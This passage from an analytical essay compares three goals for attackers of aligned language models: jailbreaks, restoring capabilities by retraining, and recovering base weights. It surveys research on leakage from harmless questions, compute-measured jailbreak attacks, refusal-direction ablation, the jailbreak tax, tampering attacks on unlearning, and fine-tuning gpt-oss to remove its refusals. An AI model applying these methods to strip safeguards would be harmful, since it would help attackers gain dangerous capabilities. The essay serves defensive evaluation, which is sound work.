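Both theorems concern filters that have no access to the model's internals. A company filtering its own model can use those internals, and CNAS notes that developers already run classifiers on internal activations as well as on inputs and outputs. The theorems don't show that classifiers with access to activations must fail.

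### What harmless answers give away

An attacker might not need any forbidden output. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes security adversaries, who try to force the model to produce something forbidden, from inferential adversaries, who want to learn something forbidden. An inferential adversary can ask individually harmless questions and combine the answers. Every output satisfies φ, so this attacker never wins the jailbreak game, even if they learn what they wanted.

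In Knudsen's grading this is closest to an information deduction, where the attacker learns something new about the plaintext without recovering it. Glukhov and colleagues measure how much the attacker learns about the correct answer to a forbidden question:

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Here p₀ is the probability the attacker assigned to the correct answer before the conversation, and p₁ is the probability afterwards. Multiplying by p₁ keeps the score low for an attacker who still doesn't believe the answer. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores 1.98, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores only 0.02, though both are ninefold increases.

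An experiment tested this using small language models as the attackers and a larger one as the target, with a filter on the target's prompts and answers. It used only WMDP questions that the filter flagged as unsafe. The comparison was PAIR, a jailbreak method in which the attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt.

| Attacking model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Filter flags per attack (biology, chemistry) |
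|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Harmless questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15, 2.07 |
| Llama-8B | Harmless questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03, 0.11 |
| Llama-8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13, 0.58 |

The harmless questions leaked more in every comparison, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance. They also triggered the filter less often. But the choice of questions put PAIR at a disadvantage, because it had to get an answer to the flagged question itself past the filter. The test also measured only whether the attacker could answer multiple-choice questions correctly, which is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

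Encryption can reduce leakage to almost nothing because only the person with the key needs to learn the message. A model has to tell its users things, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that limiting leakage also limits how useful the model can be. The model loses the most usefulness when honest users want to know much the same things as attackers.

One example defence returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing. If an answer could leak at most 0.8 and the developer's limit is 0.2, t must be 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. Honest users would then lose three-quarters of their answers too. The developer would have to limit each answer to 0.02 to keep the same total over ten independent questions, so t would fall to 2.5%. The worst case also depends on what attackers already know, which a developer can only guess.

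### Counting the attacker's computation

Most jailbreak tests report how often attacks succeed within a fixed number of queries, although some attacks use far more computation per query than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) proposed counting the basic arithmetic operations that an attack needs. Running a model takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of weights and L is the number of tokens. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 trillion operations (4 TFLOPs) to process 250 tokens.

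Researchers ran three attacks on models from several families, using 200 harmful requests and up to ten steps per request. The attacks were ready-made templates, PAIR, and a gradient-based search that needs the model's weights. A language model judged the answers. For each attack, the researchers plotted the cumulative share of successful requests against the average computation used so far.

The clearest change in ranking is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional reinforcement learning for safety.

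| Attack | Success in ten steps, Qwen3-4B | Success in ten steps, SafeRL | TFLOPs to reach 50%, Qwen3-4B | TFLOPs to reach 50%, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient search | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |

SafeRL did better than the ordinary model against templates and PAIR but much worse against the gradient search. Under PAIR, however, the ordinary model was harder to break on a small budget, and SafeRL was harder to break on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL's training covered natural-language prompts but not the strange strings that a gradient search finds.

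An attacker who can choose among the three methods would not use the gradient search on either model, since templates reach a 50% success rate with far less computation. Breaking SafeRL takes this attacker slightly more computation than breaking the other model, and the highest success rate the attacker can reach is lower, at 83% compared with 98%. The additional training therefore helped overall, though a test that used only the gradient search would suggest the opposite.

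More training does not always make a model harder to jailbreak. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion weights, at successive stages of its training. The template attack succeeded on every request for the base model, 50% after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after preference tuning, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Developers normally release the final version, but in this case the supervised fine-tuned version resisted the attack best.

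Some kinds of harm can take less computation to elicit than the average suggests. With templates, the computation needed to reach 50% on SafeRL varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. A developer worried about one kind of harm therefore needs a separate figure for it, just as a selective jailbreak needs its own test.

Counting computation can also make large models look more resistant than they are. The gradient search needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights as on one with 0.5 billion. The larger model has about 15 times as many weights, so each step takes about 15 times as much computation, and only a small part of the increase comes from needing more steps. Templates needed less than three times as much computation on the larger model.

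The paper's comparisons are more trustworthy than its absolute numbers. By its formula, the judge uses about 30 TFLOPs to read one answer, which is more than the reported total for several successful attacks. "Not reached" means only that the attack fell short within ten steps, and the researchers did not try attacks that adapt to a particular defence.

### Jailbreak results from 2026

Testers of commercial models report the hours they worked more often than the computation they used. According to CNAS, Anthropic announced in January 2026 that testers had found no universal jailbreak of its defences in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they had found narrower ones. In February, the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated attack for models whose weights are secret. In April, it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

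These figures show that a count of hours means little without a description of the attackers and their tools. The testers and models were different, so the figures don't mean that GPT-5.5 was hundreds of times easier to break.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model. CNAS says that, according to the card, the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks within days. Anthropic also explained that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles any request that Fable 5's classifiers identify as a cybersecurity request. Fable 5 therefore scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. An attacker who gets past the classifiers gains whatever cybersecurity ability Fable 5 has beyond that of Opus 4.8.

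The card for the next version shows why a result must state its grade. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. But Mythos 5.1, from the less restricted line, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. These findings are compatible because a model can fail more often on individual requests without having a severe jailbreak.

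People also disagreed about whether Fable 5 had been jailbroken. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a hacker's claim to have done so soon after launch, and Anthropic's response that it was not a real jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon and other companies then reported another jailbreak to US officials. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", but the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all public use.

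After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. The number of tasks corresponds roughly to the grades of forgery, but it is only one part of the score.

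The scale gives zero to any jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools, however many requests it works on. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell. That would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, but today every scanner detects it. Assessors can raise the score of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if it reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software. An existential jailbreak can rank above a universal one if its single answer is dangerous enough.

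## Which breaks imply which others

Knudsen's grades are ordered so that each break gives the attacker the ones below it. The three breaks for aligned models are not ordered this way. Recovering the exact weights restores a capability only under certain conditions, and restoring a capability does not imply a jailbreak. A developer who prevents jailbreaks may therefore not have prevented the other two breaks.

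### From base weights to base behaviour

A model's weights determine how it responds to any input, so an attacker who has exactly W also has the base model's function. If the recovered weights Ŵ are slightly wrong, the effect depends on how much the network magnifies the error. For a single layer with input x, there is a simple limit:

‖Ŵx − Wx‖ ≤ ‖Ŵ − W‖ × ‖x‖

Later layers can make the difference much larger. In the SpecDef example, multiplying by 3 is replaced by multiplying by 30,000 and then by 0.0001, so an error of 0.0001 in the last number doubles the output from 3 to 6. So no single tolerance ε guarantees the right behaviour for every model.

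For ordinary models, recovering the weights and recovering the function seem to go together. Horwitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.880 between their weight error and a measure of how different the recovered model's images looked from the original's. But recovering the function doesn't imply recovering the weights, since rescaled networks can have the same function and very different weights.

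### When the base model lacks the capability

Recovering the base model gives an attacker a harmful capability only if pretraining supplied it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* show how much an attacker would recover otherwise, because they are base models pretrained on data with harmful material filtered out. After the researchers removed easily guessed biosecurity questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% on the rest, and two filtered versions scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Random guessing would score 25%. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models could not compare answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

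Training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered model and one filtered model by only about two points each, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. An attacker who recovered the filtered weights exactly would win the exact-weight game but would still have to train the model on the biology. The gap is only about nine points, though, because even the unfiltered model had learned little of the biology.

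Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a much larger effect using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed medical words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. The effect grew with model size. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of its training computation to predict medical text equally well.

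Rathi and Radford trained filtered models to refuse medical questions, and the refusals generalised better than those of an unfiltered model. A refusal is therefore not evidence that the model could have done the task.

Filtering training data is less likely to remove a harmful disposition than harmful knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also distinguishes broad domains of knowledge from narrower behaviours. *Deep Ignorance* tested a model with 1.7 billion weights that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and much easier to jailbreak by putting examples of compliance in the prompt. The paper suggests that a model needs no precise knowledge to try to comply, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from only a small part of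 the training documents.

A base model that has the knowledge may still not use it when asked. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a study of older models, found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions. A base model may also continue a question instead of answering it. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) found that base models handled instructions much better when the prompt included a few example responses, even without the instructions those responses answered.

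The restoration game doesn't let the attacker add such examples, so an attacker who submits W unchanged could lose. A little fine-tuning would probably fix this, but the attacker has to count it in the budget.

### Behaviour that returns without the weights

Restoring a capability does not imply recovering the base weights. An attacker who wins the restoration game with any model can rescale its units without changing its answers, as in the two small networks that computed the same function. The attacker would also win with the rescaled model, but its weights can be arbitrarily far from W.

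That proof uses a deliberate rewriting, but ordinary training can also separate behaviour from weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, where they removed refusals from five models by editing the weights and then fine-tuned the edited models.

The models came from the Llama, Qwen and SOLAR families and had 3 to 14 billion weights. All had already learned to follow instructions. To make the edit, the researchers recorded each model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages gave a "refusal direction", d, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed this direction from the matrices that write to the model's internal state:

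W_edited = W − d(dᵀW)

They removed it completely in the Llama models. In Qwen3 and SOLAR, they varied the strength by layer, chosen to suppress refusals while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

Next, they fine-tuned all the weights of each edited model in two separate experiments. One used 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, in which about 0.1% of the examples happened to be refusals. The other used about 420 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores.

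The study's first measure is the refusal rate, the share of 100 harmful requests that a model declines, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
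| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored much of the refusal behaviour, while reinforcement learning restored almost none. The experiments used different data and settings, so they don't show that the training method caused the difference.

The second measure, the reversal fraction, is the share of the edit that fine-tuning undid:

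reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

E is the change the edit made to the weights, and U is the change fine-tuning made. ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If fine-tuning exactly reversed the edit, U would be −E and the fraction would be 1.

Suppose the part of a matrix that writes along the refusal direction is (3, 4), and the edit sets it to (0, 0), so E is (−3, −4). If fine-tuning then changes it to (0.3, 0.4), it reverses one-tenth of the edit. If fine-tuning changes it to (0.4, −0.3) instead, the weights move just as far but not back towards their old values, so the reversal fraction is zero (0.4 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0).

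Glass and colleagues also report a looser measure, ρ, which compares only the strength of the weights along the refusal direction. ρ would be one-tenth in both cases, because (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.3) both have length 0.5 and (3, 4) has length 5.

The reversal fraction averaged 0.09% over 20 runs and never exceeded 0.79%, while ρ stayed below 2%. Half of these runs used a different edit, which made answers shorter. The largest reversal was in SOLAR after supervised fine-tuning, the run in which refusals returned completely. Fine-tuning changed the weights nearly three times as much along the edited directions as along random ones, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the original.

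Even a reversal of 0.79% need not bring the weights closer to the originals. The squared distance after fine-tuning is

‖E‖² × (1 − 2 × 0.0079) + ‖U‖²

so the distance shrinks only if U is less than about one-eighth the size of E.

The study does not show how the refusals returned. Glass and colleagues measured only the matrices they had edited, so changes elsewhere may have restored them. Some of the refusals may also be newly learned, since the same fine-tuning raised the unedited SOLAR model's refusal rate from 60% to 79%. The other unedited models already refused at least 96% of the requests, so their rates could not rise much.

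The experiment also did not test an attack on an aligned model's safeguards, and the behaviour that returned was the safe one. Before the edit, the model was instruction-tuned, not a base model. The study is good evidence that behaviour can return while the weights stay almost as far from their old values as the edit left them, but it does not show that an attacker can restore a harmful capability this way.

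### What a jailbreak leaves of a model's ability

A forbidden answer does not show that the model's full ability is available, just as one forged signature does not reveal the key. The answer may be wrong, or the attack may make the model worse at the task. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the second effect:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

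The accuracy after the jailbreak counts only questions that the model answers, so refusals don't affect it. Suppose a model originally gets 90% of questions right. After a jailbreak, it answers 80 out of 100 questions and gets 36 of those right. The attack's success rate is 80%, but accuracy on the answered questions is 45%, half the original 90%, so the tax is 50%.

Checking answers about real weapons is difficult, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse questions with known answers. They gave some models a system prompt telling them not to answer questions about mathematics or biology, and fine-tuned others to refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded arithmetic problems to involve things like bombs, which triggered the model's existing safety training. They compared its accuracy on these problems with its accuracy on similar ones about unicorns and magic potions, in case the odd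 wording itself caused mistakes.

The researchers tested eight kinds of attack. On mathematics, the worst reduced the model's accuracy by up to 92% of its original level, and the largest reduction for Claude was 26%. Two attacks got Claude to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, so a test that counted only refusals would have rated them almost perfect. They found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and how much it reduced accuracy.

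The loss of accuracy comes from the attack, not from the safety training. Filling the prompt with many examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly, as did fine-tuning the model to answer again. PAIR, an attack that rewrites the prompt, was among those that reduced it most. An attacker who retrains a model may therefore get much more of its ability than one who uses a clumsy prompt.

More recent models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on science questions using 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 7.7%. Losses were larger on tasks that required more reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit from greater capability across three sizes of Llama, perhaps because they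 used different attacks.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. Their advice seems right, even though they used harmless questions as a proxy for harmful ones. A jailbreak still doesn't logically imply full access to a capability, but the strongest models may lose too little capability when jailbroken for the loss to protect anyone.

A jailbreak with no tax would still not win the restoration game, because the attacker would have to attach the jailbreak prompt to every request. An attacker who also had the weights could collect the jailbroken answers and try to train the model to give them without the prompt, but that would be a second attack, with its own access and budget.

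### Why jailbreak resistance does not protect against retraining

Suppose a developer changes only the last step of a base model so that it answers every prompt with the same refusal. No prompt can jailbreak this model, but an attacker who downloads it can retrain the last step and use the abilities that remain in the rest of the network. The attack easily meets the utility bound because the aligned model was already useless.

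In the same model, recovering the base weights doesn't imply a jailbreak. An attacker could obtain W perfectly and still get only refusals from W′. In practice, W might help the attacker search for a prompt, but what works on the base model may not work on the aligned model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's own refusal direction made it comply with a harmful request, but removing the direction found in the base model did not. This was an edit to the model's activations, so it is only indirect evidence about prompts.

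The cryptographic argument fails because the restoration and jailbreak games use different models. An attacker who recovers a signing key can forge a signature that the original public key accepts. An attacker who retrains an aligned model changes only their own copy, but the jailbreak game uses the original. Winning the restoration game therefore doesn't give the attacker anything to submit in the jailbreak game, even if they have the weights in both.

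In most real claims, the attacker's access differs too. A developer who reports that nobody found a jailbreak through an interface has tested attackers who could only send prompts. Retraining requires the weights or a fine-tuning service, so the test didn't cover it. Similarly, the security proofs for the smart cards that leaked their keys through power use didn't cover attackers who could measure that power use.

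Resistance to retraining doesn't prevent jailbreaks. SpecDef makes ordinary retraining unstable but leaves the model's outputs unchanged apart from rounding, so any prompt that reliably jailbroke the model before should still do so afterwards.

*Deep Ignorance* found a similar separation by comparing data filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of further training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. A language model wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of papers, and the models were tested with and without the abstract that contained the answer. Models trained on filtered data could use the abstract, but models with circuit breaking mostly could not. Fine-tuning, by contrast, quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the training text was harmless, while filtering resisted it.

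An attacker who already has the passage may learn little from the model's answer, so the passage test is not quite a jailbreak test. But it does show that a model without the knowledge can still produce forbidden output if someone supplies the facts. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that the developer can remove, and predicts that this method will have the same weakness.

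| If the attacker has | Do they also have | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact base weights | The base model's function | Yes | Weights determine outputs. Approximate weights need a small enough error |
| The base model's function | The exact base weights | No | Rescaled networks give the same outputs |
| The exact base weights | A restored capability | Sometimes | Pretraining must have supplied it, and the model may need tuning |
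| The exact base weights | A jailbreak of the aligned model | No | The aligned model may refuse every prompt |
| A restored capability | The exact base weights | No | Many different weights can do the task |
| A restored capability | A jailbreak of the aligned model | No | The attacker has changed a copy, not the original |
| A jailbreak | A restored capability | No | The answer may be wrong or isolated, and plain requests still fail |
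| A jailbreak | The exact base weights | No | Different base models could lead to the same aligned model |

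## Which defences and tests suit each goal

Developers seem to need a separate standard for each of the three breaks, because achieving one doesn't reliably give an attacker the other two. The main objection is that attackers take the easiest route to harm, so only the harm should count. Developers' current policies and tests contain parts of both views.

### The argument for separate standards

An attacker can succeed at one goal and fail at another, and a defence that blocks one attack can leave another open. Making all the variants from one safety-trained model should hide the base weights, but it doesn't stop retraining. SpecDef hinders retraining but not jailbreak prompts. A filter can block some of those prompts on a served model, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads the model can trivially switch the filter off.

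The last premise is that a single score hides these differences. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) used several unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology, then tried to recover it. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
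|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompts recovered almost nothing from the model with circuit breaking, but tampering recovered nearly everything. RMU did worse against prompts and better against tampering. A developer who keeps the weights private should therefore prefer circuit breaking, while one who publishes them should prefer RMU, even though it is weak. Averaging the two gains would hide this difference, because circuit breaking would score 21 points and RMU 19.5. TAR resisted both kinds of attack, but its conversation score was only 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

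These premises support separate tests more strongly than separate defences. For instance, filtering the training data can help against both retraining and jailbreaks, because a model that never learned a subject can output little about it. Most other defences are more specialised.

| Goal | Defences that may help | Suitable test | Evidence that can't replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-weight recovery | Shared safety training, few variants, full fine-tuning | Run recovery attacks on all the published variants and measure the distance from the base | Refusal rates |
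| Capability restoration | Data filtering, tamper-resistant training | Retrain the model with many settings, then score the forbidden task and general ability | Failed prompt attacks |
| Behavioural jailbreak | Refusal training, plus filters and monitoring on a served model | Attack the unaltered model with prompts and check whether the answers are correct | Failed retraining |

### The cheapest route to harm

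An attacker who wants a weapon doesn't care which security game they win. Suppose that getting the necessary help costs $500 by jailbreaking a model, $5,000 by retraining it, and $50,000 by recovering the base model and tuning that. The attacker will pay $500. If the developer spends a year making retraining a hundred times more expensive, the attacker will still pay $500. On this view, the only figure that matters is

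cost of harm = min(jailbreaking, retraining, recovering the base, any other route)

Separate standards could even mislead people, because a model might pass all three without making the public any safer. An attacker could still piece the answer together from harmless replies or download another developer's unrestricted model.

This argument is strong for deciding whether to release a model but much weaker against running separate tests, because finding the minimum cost requires estimating the cost of each route. The minimum also depends on the attacker. Someone who can only chat with a model can't retrain it, so they can't use the $5,000 route.

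A developer also needs to know what the other attacks cost to decide what to fix. If better safeguards raised the cost of jailbreaking from $500 to $20,000, an attacker with the weights would switch to retraining and pay $5,000. Raising the cost of jailbreaking above $5,000 would not help against that attacker until the developer also made retraining harder.

The formula also leaves out attackers with goals other than causing a catastrophe. A competitor might want the base weights as a starting point for commercial products. The developer could reasonably pay to prevent the theft, even if the base model were harmless.

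The sensible compromise is to test each route separately, then combine the results into one decision about harm. Separate tests would be wasteful if a single test could predict all the others.

### How far tampering tests predict prompt attacks

Che and colleagues examined whether one kind of test can partly stand in for another. They took eight checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from training with each of eight unlearning methods, added a published TAR model, and attacked each of the 65 models in eleven ways.

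Five of the attacks changed only the input. Two used the model's gradients to search for an effective string, one searched for strings to which the model assigned high probability, one had another language model repeatedly rewrite the added text, and one used a handwritten prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself. One altered its representation of the prompt, one altered its activations, and one deleted 15% of its weights. The remaining three fine-tuned it, one on encyclopedia text and two on biology papers, using low-rank updates in one case and full updates in the other. The unlearned models had not been trained against the input attacks, so these attacks could represent ones that a developer fails to foresee.

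The milder tampering attacks best predicted which models would be weak against input attacks. These attacks altered representations or activations, deleted weights, or trained the model on encyclopedia text, and their success rates tended to rise and fall with those of the input attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers followed a different pattern, but it gave a useful upper estimate of what input attacks could recover. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models.

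The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private attack that most of the research team had not seen. The correlations were weaker, and fine-tuning matched or beat the new attack on 60 of the 65 models.

The researchers also tried to predict the result of the worst input attack on models from an unlearning method they had left out of the calculation. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. The improvement was modest, and tampering results didn't consistently help predict the average result of input attacks.

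Tampering tests can also be quick. The fine-tuning attacks needed at most a few dozen training steps, while the gradient-guided searches ran the model thousands of times. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. On six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score on the forbidden material by more than 25 points.

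A developer who serves a model privately can use tampering as a stress test. If fine-tuning recovers very little, prompts will probably recover very little too. But a high fine-tuning result can greatly overestimate what prompts would recover. Fine-tuning took the circuit-breaking model to 66%, while the best prompt attack reached only 28%.

The estimate from tampering can also be too optimistic. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine models that other people had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and those of the five input attacks, though nine models are too few to be conclusive. Haize Labs, a company that tests AI models, supplied a stronger attack that works over several turns of conversation. Tampering results correlated well with the results of this attack but were not generally higher, so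 they could not serve as an upper estimate.

The correlation has other limits. All 65 models descended from one Llama model, and most were successive versions from the same training runs, so they were not independent. Tampering success on WMDP also predicted little about performance on a different set of biology questions from the UK institute. None of the eleven attacks tried to recover base weights, so the study gives no reason to think a tampering test could replace a test for that goal.

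### NeuraCrypt and the choice of goal

People can accept the results of an attack and still disagree about whether it broke anything. This happened in 2021 with NeuraCrypt, which was meant to let hospitals publish encoded X-rays so that outsiders could train models on them without learning much about the originals. NeuraCrypt cut each image into patches, passed them through a neural network with secret random weights, and shuffled the outputs.

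The designers published two challenges. In Challenge 1, the attacker receives a set of original images and a shuffled set of their encodings, and must match them. In Challenge 2, the attacker sees the encodings but not the originals, and tries to reconstruct the secret encoder, possibly with the help of public X-rays from elsewhere.

*NeuraCrypt is not private* (Carlini, Garg and colleagues, 2021) solved Challenge 1, matching all 14,643 images in under six hours on one machine. The paper includes a reply from NeuraCrypt's designers, who accepted the result but wrote that "the main NeuraCrypt challenge remains unsolved", meaning Challenge 2. They argued that Challenge 1 was unrealistic, because an attacker who already had every original image would have no reason to attack the encodings.

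Carlini and colleagues answered that an attacker could easily get some originals, for instance by having an X-ray at the hospital and asking for a copy. They also argued that NeuraCrypt didn't meet its designers' own ideal definition of privacy, which would rule out the matching attack, and that a scheme could pass Challenge 2 while offering no privacy at all.

Their example of such a scheme publishes each image unchanged, followed by a long string of random-looking bits that a secret function computes from the image. Anyone can see the patient's X-ray. But an attacker who tries to imitate the encoder does hardly better than chance at Challenge 2, because they can't predict the bits for a new image, and the string is long enough that those bits determine most of the score.

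The designers replied that recovering the raw images would also have counted as solving Challenge 2. If so, the example fails against the challenge they intended, but it still refutes the scoring rule that Carlini and colleagues analysed.

Carlini and colleagues seem to have had the stronger argument overall, because NeuraCrypt's designers defined perfect privacy for an idealised scheme but never stated what the real one guaranteed. The designers could therefore choose, after the attack, which challenge was the main one. But they were right that solving Challenge 1 doesn't show that someone with only the encodings can recover an X-ray, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that they could not do so.

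The developer of an aligned model could do the same, responding to a retraining attack by saying that nobody has jailbroken the model, or to a jailbreak by saying that the base weights are still secret. Either reply may be true, but it doesn't help users who thought "secure" meant something else. Developers can avoid this by stating the security goal before anyone attacks.

Carlini and colleagues also stressed that publishing encoded images is permanent, so an attack found ten years later would expose them all. Open-weight models have the same problem. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. The company withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. A claim about an open release should therefore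 allow for attackers with better methods and cheaper hardware than today's testers have.

### How Anthropic divides the problem

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two separate standards. The Deployment Standard makes the company's models harder to use for catastrophic harm, and the Security Standard protects their weights from theft. The company first applied both to Claude Opus 4.

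A serious break means something different under each standard. For deployment, Anthropic was most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. For security, a serious break is the theft of the weights, and Anthropic also had to specify which attackers the standard covered. In May 2025, it changed a footnote so that the Security Standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. This narrowed the access attackers were assumed to have, but their goal was still to steal the weights. The change did not affect the deployment standard.

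The current policy puts more weight on the final harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the developer's products or steal the weights. According to the policy, the argument will probably need safeguards that are hard to jailbreak to prevent misuse of the products, and precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights, such as central control of software updates.

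For more dangerous models, the policy extends the argument to well-resourced attackers and explicitly includes stolen weights that someone has modified, so it covers jailbreaks and capability restoration. The policy doesn't mention recovering a base model from an aligned one, which is reasonable for a company that doesn't publish its weights.

Much of this is advice to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyses an earlier version of the policy, notes that the old policy had presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments. Anthropic's firm commitment for chemical and biological weapons is to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones.

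The two routes also differ in how much a company can achieve. Anthropic set a goal for its internal testing to find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, and its *Previous goals* lists this as completed on October 6, 2026. Preventing theft by the most capable states is much harder. In explaining the policy's redesign, Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest level of weight security "currently not possible". A company could therefore have excellent evidence about jailbreaks and still be unable to claim credibly that its model is secure against a state that steals its weights.

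### Worst-case fine-tuning before an open release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights doesn't need to estimate the chance of theft. It can assume that attackers will have the weights and test what they could do with them. Developers have not always tested this. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety tests before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

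OpenAI did test for it before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not enough to train an equivalent model from scratch.

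The researchers separated willingness from ability. To make the model willing, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. To make it more able in biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted.

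A test of long answers about biological threats shows why this separation matters. Human experts scored only about 20%, and the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the malicious training, the model scored higher than the experts. A tester who looked only at the released model's score would have concluded that it had no useful knowledge. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

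In cybersecurity, by contrast, there were no refusals to remove because gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, no model they tested completed any task without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early.

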